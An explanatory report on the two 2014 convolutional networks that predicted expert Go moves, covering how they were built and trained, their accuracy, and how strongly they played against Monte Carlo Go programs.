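# Convolutional networks that predicted expert Go moves before AlphaGo

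## Computer Go and the prediction of expert moves before December 2014

In December 2014, two research groups independently trained convolutional neural networks (programs that learn from examples by passing small filters over a grid) to predict the next move of strong human players in the board game Go. The network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) predicted the human's move in 44% of unseen positions. The network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) predicted 55%. People remember the two networks partly because they played respectable Go without looking ahead, which no earlier move predictor had managed. They also remember them because AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that later beat professional players, followed within about a year.

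### The game and its ranks

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones stay where they are unless captured. Each player tries to control more of the board than the opponent by occupying or surrounding points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a block, and the empty points directly beside a block are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy block captures it and removes its stones. To stop players from retaking the same single stone forever, the ko rule requires a player to move elsewhere before recapturing, ideally making a threat that the opponent must answer. The game ends when both players pass.

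Amateur ranks start at roughly 30 kyu, for someone who has just learned the rules, and count down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. Van der Werf (2004), in *AI techniques for the game of Go*, puts the top of the amateur scale at 6 dan and the weakest professionals at about the level of an amateur 7 dan. One grade is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before play begins. A 5 kyu player who takes four stones against a 1 kyu player therefore has a roughly even chance of winning.

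### Why the chess recipe failed

A chess program searches a tree of its legal moves, the replies to them, and so on, as deep as time allows. It scores the positions where the search stops with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the value of the pieces and adjusts for where they stand. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, put the number of choices per turn at about 40 in chess and more than 250 in Go. Van der Werf calculated that with 250 choices per turn and a game of only 150 moves, the full tree has about 10^360 positions.

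The lack of a good evaluation function was a bigger problem for Go programmers than the number of possible moves. Go on a 9-by-9 board is less complex than chess, yet van der Werf judged the programs of 2004 to be nearly as weak there as on the full board. A count of stones is a poor guide to who is ahead, because a stone's value depends on whether its block will survive, and the players may not settle that until much later. The leading programs of the time relied on hand-written knowledge and many small local searches, and they evaluated 10 to 20 positions per second, while chess programs evaluated millions. GNU Go, a free program of this older type, became a standard opponent for testing new ideas.

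### Monte Carlo tree search

The way round the problem was to do without an evaluation function. Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* (1993) described an early attempt, a program with no Go knowledge beyond the rules that still reached about 25 kyu on the 9-by-9 board. From around 2005 several groups developed Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps a tree of positions, with a tally of wins and visits at each, and repeats four steps many thousands of times:

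1. It descends from the current position along the branches of the tree to a leaf, a position at the tree's edge.
2. From the leaf it plays a rollout, a quick simulated game in which both sides make random legal moves to the end.
3. It adds the win or loss to the tally of every position on the path back to the start, and discards the moves of the rollout.
4. It adds a new leaf to the tree.

If Black has won two of three rollouts after move A and lost the only rollout after move B, the current position has a record of two wins in four. On the next descent through the tree, the program has to weigh A's better record against how little evidence there is about B. Formulas for making this choice grow the tree deep along promising lines and leave it shallow elsewhere. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most wins, even if another has a higher percentage, because seven wins in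 ten rollouts could easily be luck, unlike 65,000 in 100,000. Later programs also bias the random choices in the rollouts, for instance towards rescuing stones from immediate capture.

In August 2009 Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on the 9-by-9 board. The full board was harder for programs. By mid-2014, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with four handicap stones, which they considered equivalent to the level of a very strong amateur.

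Besides Fuego, the networks of December 2014 played against two other programs of this kind, Pachi and the older MoGo. Each program's rank depends on its settings, because more rollouts make it stronger. Clark and Storkey guessed that Fuego, with ten seconds a move on two processor threads, played at about 2–3 kyu, and GNU Go at 6–8 kyu. At 10,000 rollouts per move, Pachi's search is somewhat reduced but still visits about two million positions.

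### Predicting the expert's move

Ten thousand rollouts, shared equally among 250 legal moves, leave 40 for each. A win rate from 40 random games is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, which is too coarse to separate a good move from a fair one. A search needs a quick way to choose which moves to try first, and programmers turned to move prediction for this.

The task is to predict where a strong human player moved next in a recorded position. Each move in a game record provides one training example, which pairs the position with the move played. The usual measure is prediction accuracy, the share of unseen positions in which the program's first choice is the move the human played. Guessing at random among 250 moves would score 0.4%. Nobody can score 100%, because strong players often disagree about the best move, as Stern, Herbrich and Graepel pointed out in *Bayesian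 Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (2006).

In *Local Move Prediction in Go* (2003), van der Werf, Uiterwijk and colleagues trained a small neural network on hand-made descriptions of the stones around a candidate move. In van der Werf's thesis, the network ranked the professional's move first in 25% of positions from 52 Japanese title games and in its top 20 in 80%. He then had it play GNU Go, always using its top-ranked move, and it lost every game. Many of its opening and middle-game moves were good, but it misplayed tactical fights, sometimes losing large groups of stones, and tended to follow its opponent around the board.

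Van der Werf, a strong kyu player, also played against GNU Go, choosing only from the network's ten highest-ranked moves. He won even when GNU Go had up to five handicap stones, and with the top twenty moves to choose from, he won a game in which it had nine. So the good moves were on the list, but the network could not tell them from nearby blunders the way a person reading ahead could.

Stern and colleagues extracted patterns from 181,000 professional games. They placed 14 nested templates around each possible move and kept more than 12 million arrangements of stones that recurred. Their model treats each expert move as a contest in which the pattern at the chosen point beat the patterns at all the other legal points, and it raises or lowers each pattern's estimated value accordingly. Accuracy rose to 34%. The system was still a weak player, and Clark and Storkey report that Go players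 rated it at 10 to 15 kyu.

*Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) also treats the expert's choice as a contest between legal moves, but represents each move as a team of features, such as a capture, a distance from the edge or a local shape. Each feature has a strength γ, and a move's strength is the product of its features' strengths. The probability that the expert picks a move is its strength divided by the total for all legal moves. The factor for distance from the previous move is 4.32 for a move right beside it and 0.21, about twenty times less, for one on the far side of the board. With only 652 training games, Coulom's method correctly predicted 34.9% of expert moves.

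Coulom wrote that choosing the most probable move still made "a terribly weak Go player", prone to huge blunders. But the same patterns greatly strengthened Crazy Stone, his Monte Carlo program. Without them, Crazy Stone won none of 192 games against GNU Go on the full board, and using them only to guide the rollouts did not help. When Coulom also used them in the tree, so that the search at each position began with the few best-ranked moves and gradually added others, Crazy Stone won 37.5% of its games, and 57.1% with four times the thinking time.

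The mathematics behind Coulom's features is also that of the Elo scale, on which chess players express strength. If players A and B have strengths γ_A and γ_B, then A wins with probability p = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), and a player's rating is 400 × log10(γ). The odds p / (1 − p) equal γ_A / γ_B, so a win rate converts directly into a difference in rating:

Elo difference = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Crazy Stone's 57.1% corresponds to odds of 1.33 and a lead of about 50 points over GNU Go. Its earlier 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6, or 89 points behind, so quadrupling the time raised its rating by roughly 140 points. The formula gives no finite number for a program that wins all its games or none. It also gives each program a single rating, so it cannot describe three programs where the first tends to beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first.

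Published accuracies from these years are hard to compare. Wistuba, Schaefers and Platzner (2012), in *Comparison of Bayesian Move Prediction Systems for Computer Go*, retrained three systems, including adapted versions of Stern's and Coulom's, on the same games with the same patterns. The prediction rates were almost identical, so the choice of learning rule evidently mattered little. Coulom's multiplication of feature strengths was a more likely weakness, since it assumes that a feature contributes the same amount regardless of the move's other features. Coulom suspected that this assumption was wrong. Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme (2013), in *Move Prediction in Go*, used a model that learns a short list of numbers for each feature and calculates from them how features interact. It reached just over 41%, and Clark and Storkey knew of no better result when they began their work.

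Over ten years, the accuracy of expert move prediction had risen from 25% to 41%. The researchers who commented on playing strength agreed that a move predictor does not play well by itself. Even a predictor with high accuracy can lose a game because of a single move that differs from the expert's.

### Convolutional networks

All these systems relied on people to choose the features, or at least the templates, whereas a convolutional network learns its own features from the raw board position.

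A convolutional network's input is a stack of 19-by-19 grids, for example one with a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and another for the opponent's stones. A filter is a small square of weights, say 3 by 3 for a single grid. The layer places the filter over each point in turn, multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero. Without a step like this, several layers could compute only what a single layer could. Each filter produces a new grid, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 grids. Because the filter uses the same nine weights across the whole board, it can detect a shape anywhere once it has learned to detect it in one place. A layer that connected every input point to every output point would need 361 × 361 = 130,321 weights for one grid.

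The next layer applies its own filters to the new grids. If the filters are 3-by-3, each output of the second layer depends on a 5-by-5 window of the board, and each output of the third layer depends on a 7-by-7 window. With nine layers, the output at the centre depends on every point of the board.

The network outputs a score z for each of the 361 points, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If there were only three points, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. In training, the program runs a recorded position through the network and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would raise the probability of the move the human played. It repeats this over millions of positions. Researchers measure accuracy on games kept out of the training.

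Sutskever and Nair (2008), in *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*, used very small convolutional networks to predict expert moves. Clark and Storkey describe a typical one as having fifteen 7-by-7 filters followed by a single 5-by-5 filter, so a point's score depended only on the board within five lines of it. One network predicted 34.6% of expert moves correctly, matching the pattern systems, and an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several networks, reached 37%.

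These networks received the last few moves as well as the stones. When Sutskever and Nair removed the previous moves from the input, the accuracy of the 34.6% network fell to 21.8%. Human players often reply close to the last move, as Coulom's factors also show, so previous moves help predict a player's next move. They are much less useful for finding the best move, which depends only on the stones, apart from ko. Some of the network's accuracy therefore came from learning players' habits. Maddison and colleagues considered the 2008 network unable to play at any reasonable level.

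Interest in larger networks came from their success in image recognition. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues used a large, deep convolutional network to beat the established methods by a wide margin. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses, was 15.3%. By 2014 Szegedy and colleagues had reduced this to 7.0% with a deeper network. Maddison and colleagues cited these results to explain why they expected deep networks to do well at Go, where a position can be treated as a small image.

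A Go position can be treated as an image, but adding or removing one stone can change which move is best, whereas a photograph of a cat is still recognizable after losing a few pixels. Many researchers had concluded that no program could learn a function that changes so abruptly. Clark and Storkey saw this as a reason to try, because deep learning theorists had claimed that many-layered networks were especially suited to complex, abruptly changing functions, and choosing a Go move looked like a hard example of one.

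## How the two networks learned to predict expert moves

Suppose it is Black's turn, and a lone white stone near the left edge has one liberty left, so Black can capture it by playing on that liberty. White has just played in the opposite corner. Both networks assign each of the 361 points a probability that an expert would play there, but they receive quite different information about the position.

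### The Edinburgh network

Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, represented each position as eight grids, or planes. Three planes mark the stones of the player to move, one for stones with a single liberty, one for stones with two, and one for stones with three or more. Three more planes do the same for the opponent. If Black is to move, a white stone with one liberty has a 1 in the plane for opposing stones with one liberty and a 0 in all the others. The seventh plane marks any point that the ko rule forbids. A ko restriction was in force for only 2.4% of the moves in the professional games they used.

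The eighth plane marks the edge of the board. A 7-by-7 filter fits entirely on the board in only 13-by-13 places, so the program surrounds the board with a margin of zeros to get a full 19-by-19 grid out of each layer. A zero also means an empty point in the first seven planes, so the margin would look like open space. The eighth plane is 0 everywhere on the board and 1 in the margin.

The first layer applies 64 filters, each with 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 weights because it spans all eight planes. Six layers of 5 × 5 filters follow, two with 64 filters, two with 48 and two with 32. The last of these outputs 32 grids of 19 × 19, or 11,552 numbers. The final layer is fully connected, so each point's score is a weighted sum of all 11,552 numbers, and the score for capturing the white stone can depend on anything on the board. This layer has about 4.2 million weights, nearly ten times as many as the seven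 convolutional layers together.

Finally, the program gives illegal points a probability of zero and applies the softmax function to the rest. It also does this during training, so the network doesn't have to learn that it cannot play on an occupied point. The network has no output for passing.

### Building in mirror symmetry

Reflecting a Go position reflects its best move too. Together, reflections and rotations give every position eight equivalent versions. Clark and Storkey could have trained on all eight, but they estimated that this would lengthen training from four days to almost a month. Instead, they made the network itself symmetric by forcing certain weights to be equal.

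One row of a small filter is enough to show why. Let its weights be a, b and c, and let the three points beneath it hold the values x₁, x₂ and x₃. The filter computes

a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃

On the mirrored board the same three values appear in reverse order, and the same filter computes

a·x₃ + b·x₂ + c·x₁

The two sums have to match for every arrangement of stones. If there is a single stone on the left, so that x₁ = 1 and the other values are 0, the first sum is a and the second is c, so a must equal c. The same argument applies from top to bottom and along the diagonals. In a 3-by-3 filter, the four corners then share one weight, the four sides share another and the centre has its own, which leaves three free weights out of nine. A 5-by-5 filter has six free weights out of 25.

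In the fully connected layer, the weight from a point to an output must equal the weight from the mirrored point to the mirrored output. Nearly all of these weights fall into groups of eight equal weights, and the network as a whole has about an eighth as many free weights.

Clark and Storkey trained a medium-sized network, with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, on professional games. To measure what each addition contributed, they then trained it again with parts left out. Each version took about a day to train.

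| Version of the medium network | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| All additions | 36.77% |
| Without the edge plane | 36.81% |
| Without the ko plane | 36.55% |
| Without excluding illegal points in training | 36.31% |
| Without liberties | 35.65% |
| Without mirror symmetry | 34.95% |
| Liberties only | 34.48% |
| No additions | 33.45% |

Mirror symmetry added 1.8 percentage points to accuracy, and liberties added 1.1. The edge plane did not improve accuracy, but with it the network ranked the expert's move slightly higher on average. The test set was large enough to keep sampling error to about 0.04 points, but there is only one figure for each version, so some of the smaller differences could come from the random starting weights in each training run.

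### Training data and accuracy in Edinburgh

Clark and Storkey trained the full-sized network separately on two collections of games. One held 81,000 professional games, and the other held 86,000 games by high-ranked players on KGS, an online Go server where people often play fast. Each collection supplied about 14.7 million positions for training and 1.3 million from separate games for testing. Training took ten passes through the data and roughly four days on a single Nvidia GTX 780 graphics card.

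The network predicted 41.1% of moves in the professional games and 44.4% in the KGS games. Clark and Storkey's conference version, *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2015), gives the same figures. On the professional games, accuracy was highest in the opening and the endgame and fell in the complicated middle game.

The Edinburgh network received no information about previous moves, so its input for the example position does not show which white stone is the newest. Clark and Storkey left this information out because they wanted to test whether a network could learn to judge a position, not just to reply near the last move. They also expected the information to hurt the network's play in actual games. In the training data, an expert chose the previous move, so its location is a good hint about where the important fight is. When the network plays, its opponent's previous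 move may be a blunder, which makes the hint much less useful.

### The larger network from Toronto and Google

Maddison and colleagues gave their network 36 planes:

| Information | Planes |
|---|---|
| Black stone, white stone or empty point | 3 |
| Liberties of the stones on the board | 4 |
| Liberties after playing at this point | 6 |
| Whether a move here is legal | 1 |
| How many turns ago a stone was played here | 5 |
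| How many stones a move here would capture | 7 |
| Whether a move here captures in a ladder | 1 |
| Rank of the player to move | 9 |

A ladder is a chase, often right across the board, in which a block repeatedly escapes to two liberties and falls back to one. In the example, White's move in the far corner now appears in the input, and the point where Black can capture has a 1 in the plane for capturing one stone, so the network does not have to work out that this move captures something. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, noted that some of these planes require the program to simulate one move ahead. The ladder plane requires reading further ahead, but Maddison and colleagues reported that it helped only slightly.

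The training games all came from KGS, and weaker dan players had contributed more of them than stronger ones. A network trained on every game would mostly imitate weaker players, but training only on the strongest players' games would have discarded most of the data. Maddison and colleagues kept all the games and used the rank planes to give the network the rank of the player making each move. For a move by a 3 dan player, the third rank plane is filled with ones and the other eight with zeros. During a game, the program can set the planes to 9 dan so that the network predicts the move of a player of that rank.

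The stack passes through twelve convolutional layers, the first with 5-by-5 filters and the rest with 3-by-3. The output layer is also convolutional and has two filters, one producing scores for Black's next move and the other for White's. The program uses the scores for the player whose turn it is. Each layer also adds a learned constant, called a bias, which has a separate value for every point of every grid. This lets the network treat the same local shape differently in the corner and in the centre.

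When readers of the Computer-go mailing list asked about the network's size in December 2014, Huang posted the sum for the best version, which had 128 filters per layer:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5 × 5 × 36 × 128 | 115,200 |
| Eleven further layers | 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 × 11 | 1,622,016 |
| Output layer | 3 × 3 × 128 × 2 | 2,304 |
| Biases of the twelve layers | 19 × 19 × 128 × 12 | 554,496 |
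| Biases of the output layer | 19 × 19 × 2 | 722 |
| Total | | 2,294,738 |

That is fewer weights than the Edinburgh network has before its symmetry is imposed. But a convolutional layer reuses each weight at all 361 points, so evaluating one position takes about 630 million multiplications, roughly four times as many as in the Edinburgh network.

Maddison and colleagues trained their network on 27.4 million positions and tested it on another 2 million from different games. They rotated or reflected each position at random. Fifty copies of the network, each on its own graphics card, processed different batches and sent corrections to a shared set of weights without waiting for one another. After 25 passes through the data, the researchers ran three more on a single card, with smaller and smaller corrections.

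Accuracy depended heavily on size:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% |

Increasing the number of filters in a three-layer network from 16 to 128 raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and adding nine layers raised it by another seven. The largest network ranked the human's move in its top ten in 94% of positions. This may be the more useful measure for a search program, which could ignore more than 200 legal moves and seldom miss the one the human chose.

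Maddison and colleagues also tried forcing the filters to be symmetric in smaller networks with fewer inputs. With three layers of 64 filters, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.3%. The benefit disappeared with six layers of 192 filters, where accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.4%. This is consistent with the Edinburgh result, because Clark and Storkey compared symmetric filters with no treatment of symmetry, whereas Maddison and colleagues' training data already included rotated and reflected positions, from which a large enough network can learn the symmetry. Symmetric filters also have the drawback that no single filter can distinguish a stone on the left of a point from one on the right.

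### Why 44% and 55% are hard to compare

The eleven-point difference between the two results may not be due only to network size. The groups used different selections of KGS games, and only the larger network received previous moves, which had added almost 13 points to the result of Sutskever and Nair's small network.

Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, asked on the mailing list how much the last-move information and the extra tactical planes had contributed. Silver replied that nobody had measured it. He said last-move information in particular made a big difference, and guessed that the Edinburgh network would already be "close to 50%" with "those features". It isn't clear whether he meant the last move alone or the tactical planes as well.

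In *deep convolutional neural network*, a discussion among developers of the Go program Oakfoam, Schmicker (2014) described his attempts to train the large Edinburgh network himself. In January 2015, with only the stones as input, it reached 41% accuracy on the KGS games he had trained it on. After he added the last four moves to the input, it reached about 48% on KGS games it had not trained on. The results are in line with Silver's guess, but the test is rough because the two numbers come from different positions and neither version had liberties as input.

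Maddison and colleagues' own symmetry experiment gives another indication. Their three-layer network with symmetric filters, which had only one previous move as input and none of the extra tactical planes, scored 44.3%, almost the same as the eight-layer Edinburgh network. Previous moves probably account for about half of the eleven-point difference, and the rest comes from some mixture of size, training data and the other inputs.

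Members of the list disagreed about whether this half counts as knowledge of Go. Stefan Kaitschick called last-move information "a kind of self-delusion" and expected a predictor without it to be more robust. Petr Baudiš, who co-wrote Pachi, answered that human players also rely heavily on the last move, especially when reading out a tactical sequence.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of games. Schmicker's network predicted 48% of moves in KGS games but 43% in professional games, and the Edinburgh network predicted 44.4% and 41.1%. Amateur games therefore seem easier to predict than professional ones, although Tian and Zhu considered them noisier. Maddison and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they trained on "human professional games", but according to their data section, the games came from KGS and the players were "of varying rank". Their 55% should therefore be compared with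 the Edinburgh network's 44.4%, not its 41.1%.

Van der Werf, whose own network had reached 25% accuracy a decade earlier, found 55% impressive enough to seem "a bit suspicious". He wondered whether players mostly reproduce the same patterns, and asked for a test on professional games more recent than any in the training data. Tian and Zhu later ran a similar test with KGS games, training on games from before 2012 and testing on games from 2013 to 2015. Their accuracy was slightly higher than that of Maddison and colleagues.

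### The comparison with a human player

According to the same abstract, the network equalled the accuracy of a 6 dan human player. That player was Huang, the paper's second author, who correctly predicted 52% of the moves in randomly chosen test positions, with a margin of ±5.8 points. If the margin is a standard error, as it is for the paper's other results, he looked at about 75 positions. His true accuracy could then easily be from 41% to 63%, a range that also includes the Edinburgh network's 44%.

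Silver told the mailing list that Huang had been tired when he took the test, and invited others to try it on 200 positions. Even 200 positions would have left a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points per person. Van der Werf joked about how much worse a 6 dan human would do without the move history.

The result makes it plausible that the network predicted moves about as well as one strong amateur, but it is weak evidence about strong players in general. It is also weak evidence about how well the network understood Go, because many of the moves came from players weaker than Huang, and a perfect player would not have chosen the moves that were mistakes.

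Clark and Storkey said their network had not reached human level. The expert's move was sometimes not among its top 40 choices. They thought a human expert given 40 guesses would almost always include it, but they did not test this.

### Cost, and the case for larger networks

Hugh Perkins, another reader of the mailing list, estimated the cost of repeating the training on rented computers. For the Edinburgh network, he assumed two machines running for four days at 65 cents an hour each, or about $125. He scaled this up by the number of passes, positions and layers to get $2,025 for the larger network. The factors he listed come to about $1,340, however, and they ignore the larger number of filters. The larger network needed about four times as many multiplications per position and processed about five times as many positions, which suggests a cost of roughly $2,600. Whichever figure is right,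 an organisation could easily afford it, as Perkins remarked. The estimates cover only the final training runs, and both groups also trained many other networks.

Both teams predicted that larger networks would do better. Clark and Storkey wrote that running time was their main limit, and that adding layers or filters had almost always raised accuracy. Their full-sized network was more accurate than the medium one by more than four percentage points on the same professional games. In Maddison and colleagues' table of network sizes, results improved with every increase in size.

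Both groups also pointed to the small difference between accuracy on training positions and accuracy on new ones. It was under one percentage point in Edinburgh, and half a point for the ten-layer network at Google. The networks therefore showed little sign of being too large for their data, which would have led them to memorise the training positions and do much worse on new ones. Taken alone, this is weaker evidence than the gains from size, because the difference would also be small if the networks were already close to the limit of how predictable human players are.

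Tian and Zhu, working at Facebook, tried larger networks the following year. A 12-layer network with 384 filters per layer predicted 57.1% of moves, and one with 512 filters predicted 57.3%, so tripling or quadrupling the previous year's number of filters gained only about two percentage points. Networks with 16 and 17 layers did slightly worse, at 56.6% and 56.4%. AlphaGo's policy network also reached 57%.

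## How well the networks played without search

A network that predicts 55% of expert moves plays something else in the other 45% of positions. Some of those moves are as good as the expert's and some lose the game, but all of them count as misses when measuring prediction accuracy. If a player makes 120 moves in a game and each has a 1% chance of being a fatal blunder, the chance of finishing without one is 0.99^120, or about 30%. Replacing every blunder with the expert's move would raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

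Clark and Storkey also thought that their network, which had learned from positions in games between strong players, might choose badly in positions that experts rarely produce. A poor move by the network or its opponent could lead to such a position, and a bad reply would take the game even further from the training data. To find out how much this mattered, both groups had their networks play whole games, always choosing the legal move with the highest probability.

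### The Edinburgh network's games

The Edinburgh network could not choose to pass, so at the end of a game it would have run out of useful moves and begun to destroy its own position. Clark and Storkey therefore made it pass whenever its opponent did, which ended the game, so the network never had to judge when a game was over. The opposing program could also resign, and it counted the score.

They played 200 games for each combination of network, opponent and scoring rules:

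| Network | GNU Go, Chinese rules | GNU Go, Japanese rules | Fuego 1.1, Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sized, trained on KGS games | 86% | 85% | 12% |
| Full-sized, trained on professional games | 87% | 91% | 14% |
| Medium-sized, trained on professional games | 71% | 67% | not played |

GNU Go 3.8 played at level 10, its highest, and Fuego had ten seconds a move. The sampling error is two to three percentage points, so the two full-sized networks were about equally strong. Clark and Storkey thought training on professional games might have given a slight advantage, because many KGS games are fast and of lower quality.

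"Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go" estimated its network's rank at 4–5 kyu, because the network was clearly stronger than GNU Go, which the paper put at 6–8 kyu, and clearly weaker than Fuego, which it put at 2–3 kyu. A human player normally needs years of study to reach 4–5 kyu. However, the estimate depends on the paper's guesses about the two programs' ranks, and the network did not play any ranked humans.

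The medium-sized network's result is perhaps more surprising, because it beat GNU Go in about 70% of games despite predicting only 36.8% of professional moves, fewer than some earlier systems that had played poorly.

### How far the larger network matched Monte Carlo tree search

Maddison and colleagues tested their 12-layer network against four programs:

| Opponent | Rollouts per move | Games won by the network | Standard error |
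|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | none | 97.2% | 0.9 |
| MoGo | 100,000 | 45.9% | 4.5 |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% | 3.7 |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% | 2.1 |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% | 7.8 |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% | 5.8 |

Maddison and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their network matched a leading Monte Carlo program that searches two million positions before each move. This holds for Pachi at 10,000 rollouts and the older MoGo at 100,000, since both scores are within one standard error of 50%.

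The network won nearly half its games against Pachi with 10,000 rollouts, but it did not match Monte Carlo tree search in general. Fuego, also with 10,000 rollouts, beat the network in about three games in four, although the large standard error implies that they played only about 30 games. When Pachi had 100,000 rollouts, the network won only one game in nine, a drop of about 345 Elo points.

Even the result against the weaker Pachi depends on whether Pachi searched during the network's turn, which Maddison and colleagues did not report. Tian and Zhu later tested a network of similar size against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts. It won 55.7% of games when Pachi searched only on its own turn, but 43.3% when Pachi searched on both turns.

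Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer on the Computer-go mailing list, thought the network did not seem much stronger than the Edinburgh one, since both had won about one game in eight against Fuego. Huang realised that Clark and Storkey had used the 2011 release, Fuego 1.1, while his own group had used a much stronger development version. He retested the 12-layer network against Fuego 1.1, and it won 56% of games when Fuego had five seconds a move and 33% when it had ten.

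Huang's computer was faster than the one in Edinburgh, so neither time limit reproduces the original conditions exactly. He estimated that his network was 220 to 310 Elo points stronger than the Edinburgh network. The win rates correspond to a lead of about 220 points in the ten-second games and 390 in the five-second games. The win rates of 97.2% and 86% against GNU Go differ by about 300 points.

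Maddison and colleagues could also change their network's strength without retraining it, by changing the one input that set the rank of player to imitate. The network won 49% of games against a fixed 10-layer network when set to 1 dan and 68% when set to 9 dan, a gain of about 135 Elo points.

### Accuracy and playing strength

Maddison and colleagues tested networks of five sizes against GNU Go. The table gives their win rates. The last two columns were calculated for this report from those rates, using the Elo formula.

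| Network | Prediction accuracy | Wins against GNU Go | Elo difference | Elo gained per extra point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 | |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% | +84 | 63 |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% | +293 | 66 |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% | +501 | 63 |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% | +616 | 165 |

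In Elo points, the first four networks lie almost on a straight line, gaining about 64 points for each percentage point of accuracy, although the win rate seems to jump between the first two networks and then level off. The fifth network is about 70 points above the line, but the sampling error in the step from the fourth network to the fifth is just as large. The first three steps agree more closely than their sampling errors would suggest, so the line is probably less exact than it looks.

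Maddison and colleagues called the effect of using larger networks "a qualitative jump in performance". A very similar dispute began in 2022 over large language models. Some researchers reported "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Others replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure, and that the same models would show steady improvement if measured differently.

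The Go results support the second view, at least for win rates. A program's win rate against a fixed opponent stays near zero while the program is much weaker, then rises quickly once the two are close in strength. On this line, going from 10% wins to 90% takes only about 12 percentage points of accuracy. Extending the line down to 25% accuracy gives less than one win in 2,000 games, and van der Werf's network, which had that accuracy, lost every game to GNU Go. But a forecaster who had seen only networks that always lost could not have fitted this line, because win rates of zero give no finite Elo difference. The jump in win rate was still real, since a program that beats GNU Go is useful in ways that one losing every game is not.

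The Edinburgh network falls far above the line. With 44.4% accuracy, it should have been about 145 Elo points weaker than GNU Go and won 30% of their games. It won 86%, which makes it 315 points stronger than GNU Go and puts it about 460 points above the line.

The most likely reason is that the Edinburgh network lacked the previous-move input, which raises accuracy more than strength. If that input would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, as Silver guessed, the line predicts a 78% win rate. That removes most of the discrepancy, leaving about 100 points.

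The rest might come from using previous moves as input, which Clark and Storkey expected to harm play in actual games. Maddison and colleagues called this an interesting hypothesis but said they had not tested it.

Aya, a Monte Carlo program in the same comparison, also supports the role of previous moves. Its move predictor used Coulom's method, in which distance from the previous move is an important feature. The predictor got 38.8% of moves right and won 6% of games against GNU Go, almost exactly on the line. Accuracy is therefore a good guide to strength among networks with the same inputs and training games, but a poor one otherwise.

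### Large groups and ladders

Maddison and colleagues published a game in which their network beat Fuego running 100,000 rollouts, and noted good shape, standard corner sequences and complicated ko fights in the game. They also reported that the network sometimes misjudged the whole board, and seemed to misjudge whether a large group of stones would live.

A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Whether a group can make two eyes often depends on an exact sequence of moves, and one stone far from the centre of the fight can change the result. A network that misjudges a large group can lose the game even if most of its other moves are excellent.

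Tian and Zhu gave a rather different account of Darkforest, a similar network they built at Facebook in 2015. They thought it was very strong in whole-board play but weak in local fighting. But their examples of this weakness also involved life and death, such as failing to make two eyes or losing a large group in a race to capture.

Darkforest occasionally misplayed ladders too. Tian and Zhu suspected this was because ladders are rare in real games. Strong players see how a ladder will end and do not play it out, so a network trained only on their games has few examples of the later moves to learn from. Tian and Zhu added a small search to handle ladders.

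### Later Go networks

Tian and Zhu's first version of Darkforest won 27% of games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts, compared with 11% for Maddison and colleagues' network. Their best version, darkfores2, won 73%. They trained it on professional games to predict the next three moves instead of one, and tuned the training more carefully.

Tian and Zhu reported that prediction accuracy had risen by only about two percentage points. On the line from the GNU Go games, that corresponds to about 130 Elo, whereas the rise in win rate against Pachi from 11% to 73% corresponds to more than 500. The groups used different versions of Pachi, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Tian and Zhu also reported a rise from 12.5% to 89.7% against Fuego, which is less informative because they played the weaker Fuego 1.1.

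On KGS, darkfores2 held a stable rank of 3 dan against human players and once beat a 6 dan player three times in a row. This is much better evidence of human-level strength than the Edinburgh estimate, although the program did use some search. Besides the ladder search, it used random games to decide when to resign and which stones were dead at the end.

In a smaller project at Stanford, Barratt and Pan trained a 23-layer network for five days on a single consumer graphics card (*Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2019). The network predicted moves in professional games with 47% accuracy. It also beat GNU Go and some 10 kyu players on a public server, but Barratt and Pan did not give win rates.

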